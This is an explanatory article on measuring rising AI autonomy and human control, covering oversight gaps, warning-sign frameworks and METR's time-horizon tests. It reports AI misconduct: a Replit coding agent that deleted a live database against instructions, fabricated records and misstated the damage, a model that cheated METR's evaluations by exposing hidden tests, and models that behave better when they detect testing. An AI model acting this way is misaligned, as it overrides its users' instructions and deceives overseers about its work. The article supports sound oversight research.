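# Observable indicators of rising AI autonomy, and how far they can be trusted

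## Autonomy, control and the gap between them

Indicators of rising AI autonomy are measurable developments that people take as signs that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are acting and improving more on their own while human control fails to keep up. Examples include longer tasks completed without help, training methods in which AI systems grade AI systems, programs that rewrite their own code, and announcements that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, has arrived. How much weight an indicator deserves depends on what it measures, and people use "autonomous AI" to refer to several quantities that can change independently.

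### Models, agents and training loops

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They run enormous numbers of examples through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strengths of the connections, known as weights, when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main rounds of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines it for particular uses.

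Much post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, from an automatic check, such as tests that the model's code must pass, or from another model. When another model provides the score, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

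Once a model supplies the scores or the examples, training can run as a loop. The model generates a batch of training material, called synthetic data, developers train the model on the best of it, and the improved model generates the next batch. An early success of this approach was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used no records of human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* People had still chosen the goal, and the rules of Go determined who had won, but most useful work has no comparable rules for judging success.

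Using model-made data is not always self-improvement, either. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This spreads existing abilities cheaply, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the stronger model must already exist.

An agent is a language model given tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The model receives a goal and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it finishes or someone stops it. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent.

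### One agent, run two ways

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how much can change while the model stays the same. In its original default setting, it asks for approval before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A programmer who wants a bug fixed reads each proposed command or edit and clicks to allow it.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI component, a classifier, examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an agent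 that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started in this mode at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can inspect before accepting them.

If the same model does the same job under both arrangements, its capability (what it could do) is identical. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers.

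Autonomy is how much an AI system does and decides without a human directing or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a choice that developers make and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A programmer who directs an agent throughout a task is close to an operator, while a user who sleeps as the agent works is at most an observer. On this view, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, and a weak agent that does simple arithmetic in the background all day has a good deal. A benchmark score is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025)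 notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy.

Permission is what a system may touch: which files, accounts, networks and machines. It can stay the same day and night. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole directories, however the agent is running. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents with staff, who may be able to do a job but still need a signature first. Its scale of "allowed autonomy" covers both what an agent may touch and what it may do without approval. The two are worth separating, because an agent can run unwatched inside a sealed test environment, or have access to a factory's controls but need approval each time it uses them. The stakes also depend on whether people can undo an action. The framework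 classes a change saved to a code repository as reversible and a command sent to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

Neither arrangement need change the speed of improvement, or how quickly each new system surpasses the last. Zhou's team uses its overnight agents to raise the test scores of driving software, which is separate from the agents, and this work does not in itself retrain the model they run on. Models could also improve quickly while people approved every step they took. Autonomy can grow without a new model, too. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lengthened smoothly across model releases, without the jumps one would expect if capability alone were responsible. The company infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

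### What control requires

Control is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, stop it and correct it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

More autonomy does not by definition mean less control, and a programmer clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the programmer is in charge. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or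 89%. Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These figures come from a company explaining a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment where a bad command could not hurt their own projects, so people guarding their own files may do better. Even so, the difference between the two checks is large. Humans caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding this kind of human approval to the automated check would have made almost no difference.

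Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. The overnight run only partly met that standard. Zhou could read in the morning what the agent had done and reject its three proposals, but for seven hours he relied mostly on the classifier to stop the agent while it was acting. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each step by hand when his agent is working on live infrastructure. A correction the next morning could come too late there.

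### The oversight gap

Whether control is adequate depends on how much of it the work needs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give this comparison a name. Their subject is research and development inside AI companies. They say that someone has oversight of that process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is then a subtraction:

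oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They add a third quantity, oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available for oversight. Capacity limits how much oversight people can achieve but does not guarantee that they achieve it, because a company may skip checks to save time or money. The same definitions apply to other kinds of AI work.

Suppose a team's agents produce code that needs 40 hours of careful checking a week. The team's reviewers have 30 hours available but spend only 20. That leaves a gap of 20 hours, half of it by choice, because 10 available hours went unused. If the agents double their output and nothing else changes, the gap grows to 60 hours. An automated checker that does 60 hours' worth of checking would then close the gap, but only if it checks as well as a careful person would. In practice, nobody can measure the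 need for oversight this precisely, partly because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by tracking changes in the need rather than its absolute level.

They see ways for automation to narrow the gap. AI systems leave extensive records of their work, including logs and written intermediate reasoning, so an auditor can see more of an agent's work than of a human colleague's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools can do some of the checking, perhaps better or more cheaply than people. Automating routine work would free researchers for oversight, although a company might use that time to build stronger models instead. And if AI systems come to make fewer mistakes than people, their work will need less checking.

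Other effects of automating research make oversight harder. Automated researchers work faster than people, so they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review each hour. Their results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics or contain errors that people are bad at spotting. Human researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice faults, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people to check the work. Faster progress makes each decision matter more while leaving less time to think about it. AI systems may also exploit flaws in how their work is scored (reward hacking), which adds to the checking needed.

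Theory does not settle which set of effects is stronger, and both are visible at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of AI-written code has grown. It also reports that an automated reviewer, run over every past change to the company's code, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the rest would still have reached users. When the same model family writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may also share the writer's blind spots.

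### Machines that design machines

The gap between autonomy and control matters most when the work is building the next AI system. The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" as the process repeated. This assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going, but shortages of computing power or slow experiments could stop it. Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

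Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the process in which AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term for a system that could develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says of its own work, "We are not there yet". Scientific American quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, describing the stage reached by October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". People were still setting the goals and judging the results. The concern about oversight applies even before AI systems can complete the full loop, because an error that reviewers miss in one model may shape the next one, which by then may be doing more of the reviewing.

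How likely rising autonomy is to lead to a loss of control remains in dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, and treats that as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible as models become more autonomous. Public bodies also have different priorities, with South Korea's AI Safety Institute including loss of control in its work and its American counterpart concentrating on weapons and cybersecurity. Autonomy and control are both changing, so evidence is needed on whether autonomy is rising faster than control, and a record length of unsupervised work measures only autonomy.

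## What makes a development a warning sign

Agents that work for longer without help would appear whether human oversight were failing or keeping up. How much a development should worry us depends on how much more likely it is if oversight is failing than if it is keeping up. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns that comparison into a number.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

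The rule starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose an observer thinks 5% of AI companies have a dangerous oversight gap, meaning their AI work gets far less checking than it needs. The percentages in the next two cases are made up for illustration.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous companies and 60% of the safe ones would announce a record benchmark score. Then 45 dangerous companies and 570 safe ones would announce one. Since only 45 of those 615 companies are dangerous, an announcement raises an observer's estimate that a company is dangerous from 5% to about 7%.

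In the other case, a company's staff discover that an agent has been hiding failed experiments from its reviewers. Suppose staff discover this at 50% of the dangerous companies and 2% of the safe ones. That makes 25 dangerous companies and 19 safe ones, so the estimate rises to about 57%. Record scores are more common than hidden failures at dangerous companies, but they change the estimate far less because they are also common at safe ones.

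The likelihood ratio captures this difference. It is how much more often an indicator appears when the danger is real than when it is not: 90/60, or 1.5, for the record score and 50/2, or 25, for the hidden failures. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, or about 7%, and multiplying them by 25 gives 25 to 19, or about 57%.

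The absence of a sign is also evidence. If staff find no hidden failures, the estimate falls only from 5% to 2.6%, because half of the dangerous companies never make such a discovery. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would together raise a 5% estimate to about 15%, but only if they are independent. Longer tasks, higher benchmark scores and more AI-written code may all result from one stronger model, in which case their combined evidence is closer to that of one sign than three.

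Weather forecasters can count how often a falling barometer came before a storm, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching a thousand Earths to learn whether a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. With only one Earth, people have to judge a result's significance by how it was achieved. Some had expected that a computer would need to be well on the way to general intelligence to become chess champion. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods so specific to chess that, in Yudkowsky's view, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. He saw more significance in AlphaGo's success at Go because its methods were more general.

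A probability alone does not settle what to do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. For someone who accepts that, a sign that raises the estimate from 5% to 7% changes little, because a 5% chance already justified making it a priority.

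### Lead time, gaming and visibility

A good indicator has lead time, meaning it appears early enough for people to act on it. Without lead time, even a sign with a very high likelihood ratio can be useless. If an AI system defeated every attempt to shut it down, that would be near-conclusive evidence of lost control, but it would leave no time to respond. Early signs are usually less certain because they tend to have more innocent explanations. The lead time needed also depends on who has to respond, since a company can pause an agent within minutes, while a legislature may need years to pass a law.

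People and models can also distort an indicator. Chan and colleagues point out that test questions can leak into training data, that companies may leave out weak results, and that they may, for fear of government intervention, understate how much research they have automated. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found in 2025 that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly. Misbehaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour, which may only show that the model noticed the test.

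Public visibility also matters, because outsiders can act only on what they can see. An indicator may bear on autonomy, control or both. A long unsupervised run is evidence only about autonomy, while a fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch shows weakening control. A company that starts letting agents launch training runs without sign-off has given them more autonomy and reduced its own control.

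### The dispute over clear warnings

Yudkowsky's title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. As groups of three students filled out questionnaires, smoke began to enter the room. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. But an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, so a sign's visibility can be unrelated to its likelihood ratio.

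Yudkowsky expects ambiguous signs before AGI but no clear alarm, and he argues this partly from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these forecasts because they failed, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. That supports his point, because a statement experts make equally often whether a technology is near or far has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence either way.

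He also looks at what leading AI scientists have said would convince them that AGI was imminent. They would have to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or talk with an AI that struck them as truly intelligent. All of these would happen at the very end, so they would give almost no advance warning.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni took the opposite view in MIT Technology Review in 2020. He proposed four "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air: AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that can do the whole job, and assistants that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. To show that the last was still far off, he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know.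 Once AI reached one of these milestones, he wrote, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about…"* agrees that most of these canaries would be informative but disputes that they would come early enough to prepare. It argues that an AI that could do everything a doctor does would already be close to general human ability, while preparing for AGI might take many years. It compares waiting for the canaries to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak has begun.

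Chatbots have since triggered Etzioni's conversation canary, but no general alarm followed. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists more feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems achieved them without convincing most people that AGI was close. This record supports Yudkowsky's prediction that people would not agree on any sign. It doesn't show whether these feats were weak evidence or strong evidence that people explained away.

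*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying warning signs without relying on one person's intuition. Researchers first choose an event to watch for, such as AI that matches an average adult on economically useful thinking. They then ask experts from several fields what current systems lack, and treat each missing ability as a milestone. The experts map these milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The warning signs, or "canaries", are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or block the way to something important.

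Cremer and Whittlestone tried this method using interviews with 25 experts and identified three candidate warning signs. One is the ability to represent the world in separate parts, which they expect to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Another is flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old conclusions. The third is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They drew the map themselves instead of convening experts to do it, so the result illustrates the method but does not test it. None of the candidates has a defined threshold, and people could argue for years about whether a given model has flexible memory. All three are also capabilities, so they don't show whether anyone can supervise the AI.

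The method depends on a delay between the canary and the event, but Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress. They would accept some false alarms to miss fewer real warnings. They also warn that a good map of milestones might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so even a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI could serve as an alarm if people had agreed on it beforehand and rehearsed the response. On this view, a warning scheme needs a stated trigger as much as it needs good evidence.

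### Seven behaviours and six warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow their approach from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. The Institute for Security and Technology drew up a similar list for AI after four closed meetings with companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. It has seven indicators:

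- Scheming: covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to follow instructions. Gaps in the model's written reasoning, or invented justifications, may give it away.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people. One clue is a difference between answers in tests and in real use.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, for instance by concealing errors.
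- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the system may have. Unusual network connections and permission requests can reveal it.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training examples but is not what people wanted.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates. The institute also places recursive self-improvement here, as a future concern.

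The likelihood ratios of the documented cases vary widely. As a case of goal misgeneralisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and without a comparable figure for them, the 12% is weak evidence about loss of control. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for an agent copying itself to an outside server during real work.

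The list also misses one kind of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from "passive" loss, in which people stop supervising it in any meaningful way. All seven indicators are behaviours of AI systems, so none would show that a company's engineers had stopped reading AI-written code.

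The institute combines the indicators into a colour-coded scale, shortened here:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; or indicators growing more frequent or sophisticated |
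| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing its own objectives with cascading effects |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the present level. Their cases include incidents in real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1. Beyond that, the wording allows more than one level, as one of their main examples shows. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The institute links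 this one case to deception, self-preservation and scheming.

The incident fits Level 2 because it is isolated. It also meets a condition for Level 3 because the same system showed more than one indicator. It has three of the four features in the first part of Level 4: three indicators at once, concealment and measurable harm. It lacks the fourth, "widespread" incidents, and it is unclear from the schema whether all four are required. The classification also depends on a guess about motive, because an agent that invented records only to get past validation checks would leave much the same traces as one trying to avoid shutdown.

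The scale specifies counts of two and three indicators but doesn't quantify "multiple" or "widespread", so two careful analysts could choose different levels on the same day. The upper levels also give less advance warning. Level 1 can give warning before anything goes wrong in real use, as can Level 2 when it rests on research findings. By Level 4, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, the systems may already be in use at scale.

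### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of how far AI companies have automated their own research and whether oversight is keeping up. These cover the human side, which the institute's list leaves out. They describe the two comparisons of AI ability as leading indicators and say that many of the 14 lag, but they don't classify every metric. The table below classifies the rest as leading or lagging based on what each one records.

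| Group | Metric | What it would measure | Bears on | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Automation | Leading |
| | 2. Human and AI comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams | Both | Leading |
| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Oversight | Staged test |
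| | 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency to sabotage, cheat or deceive | Oversight | Staged test |
| | 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Automation | Lagging |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Reported AI use and time saved | Both | Lagging |
| | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching training runs | Both | Lagging |
| Operational | 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI work | Both | Lagging |
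| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI work, by how closely people reviewed it | Oversight | Lagging |
| | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Oversight | Lagging |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Both | Lagging |
| | 12. Use of computing | Share going to internal agents, training and customers | Automation | Lagging |
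| | 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Automation | Lagging |
| | 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Both | Current rules |

Several of these indicators have likelihood ratios close to 1 on their own. Computing can take a larger share of research spending because AI is replacing researchers, but also because chips cost more or the company is training a bigger model. Headcount could even rise as AI automates more of the research. While some steps still need people, automating the rest can make those people more valuable, and a company may hire more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also become more common, that is more worrying than either change alone.

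The metrics can also show little change when there is reason for concern. Suppose AI does almost all of a company's research except choosing its direction. Chan and colleagues warn that automating that last step might barely change the metrics, yet progress could accelerate dramatically.

Oversight retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. If reviewers check as carefully as before and find more defects, the work needs more oversight than it used to. But these retrospectives are among the hardest metrics to collect, because a company must track which work is AI-generated and agree on what counts as a defect. The results could also embarrass the company. Scores on AI research tests are easy to collect, and companies with good scores are glad to publish them. So outsiders tend to see more evidence about autonomy than about control, although several companies publish misalignment tests.

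None of the 14 metrics has a trigger value. This is the main objection in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which asks what value would indicate excessive risk. The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report similar figures about their own research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. (The capability thresholds in company safety policies apply mainly to what a model can do.) The paper also calls the metrics lagging indicators, even the scores on AI research tests that Chan and colleagues consider leading. Both descriptions can be right, because such a score may come before a company hands its research over to AI but after the model already exists, and perhaps after staff have started using it.

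Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. Such an audit would directly measure one part of control, but it remains a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who doubts that red lines for automated research can work, because the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. For example, a limit on the share of AI-written code would be easy to check, but a company could exceed it and still review its code very well, or stay below it with almost no review.

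## Tests of how long a task AI can finish alone

Tests of AI ability are the easiest of these indicators to collect, and the most influential one measures ability by how long tasks take people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published this measure since March 2025 under the name "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This is easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, and the chart of horizons against release dates has become well known outside AI research. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

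### How METR takes the measurement

METR begins with a suite of tasks, which had 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few minutes or less, and the longest take more than a day. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four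 hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

To test an AI agent, METR connects a model to software that gives it tools, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and then does six independent runs of each task in the main suite, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on another. Automatic searches and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The time the agent takes does not affect the result.

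The last step turns successes and failures into a single number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling counts as one equal step. The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, p is the chance that the model completes it, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

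The same curve gives the 80% horizon. At 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the task must be 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. A model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about two hours. The ratio is similar in METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

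Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would need a much higher success rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. The same slope implies a 99% horizon of about three minutes for the ten-hour model. METR does not publish its own estimate at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

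A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability came from tasks it failed every time, where running it again would not help.

### From minutes to days

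METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the longest horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, leaves that long-run figure unchanged at 196 days but finds faster growth in recent years. The horizon doubled every 131 days, a little over four months, among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies a horizon by about three, every 131 days by about seven, and every 89 days by about seventeen.

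Some of the faster pace came from changing the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
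|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 h or more | above the reliable range |

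The first four rows are the January estimates. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) explains that modelling assumptions affect the estimates more as models come close to solving every task in the suite.

The result for Opus 4.6 surprised Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this prediction already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for many of them are guesses.

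Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Estimating a 50% horizon requires both easier tasks that the model mostly completes and harder tasks that it mostly fails. If a model completes nearly everything, its results give a rough lower limit on its horizon but almost no upper limit.

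### The model that cheated

The next major test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced three very different horizons from the same set of runs. In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) says the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its interim submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

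METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. When METR excluded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

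The three results rest on different assumptions about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task within the rules, although it may simply have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success treats finding a leaked answer as equal to doing the work. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the upper end of the curve. The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

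METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model whose measurements are uncertain, but it cannot show whether progress has departed from the trend, because it assumes that the trend has held. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

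METR believes that the wording of its instructions and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so rephrasing them could change a model's measured horizon even if its ability stayed the same. Better detection of cheating would therefore not fully solve the problem.

### The November 2026 readings

METR published a longer and broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with open-ended tasks that no program can score.

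Time horizons have continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is well above Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, although the two figures are based on different tasks. Most of the human completion times in the longer suite are also estimates, a weakness the old suite had only in part. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, so the tasks METR most needs for measuring strong models are also the hardest to time.

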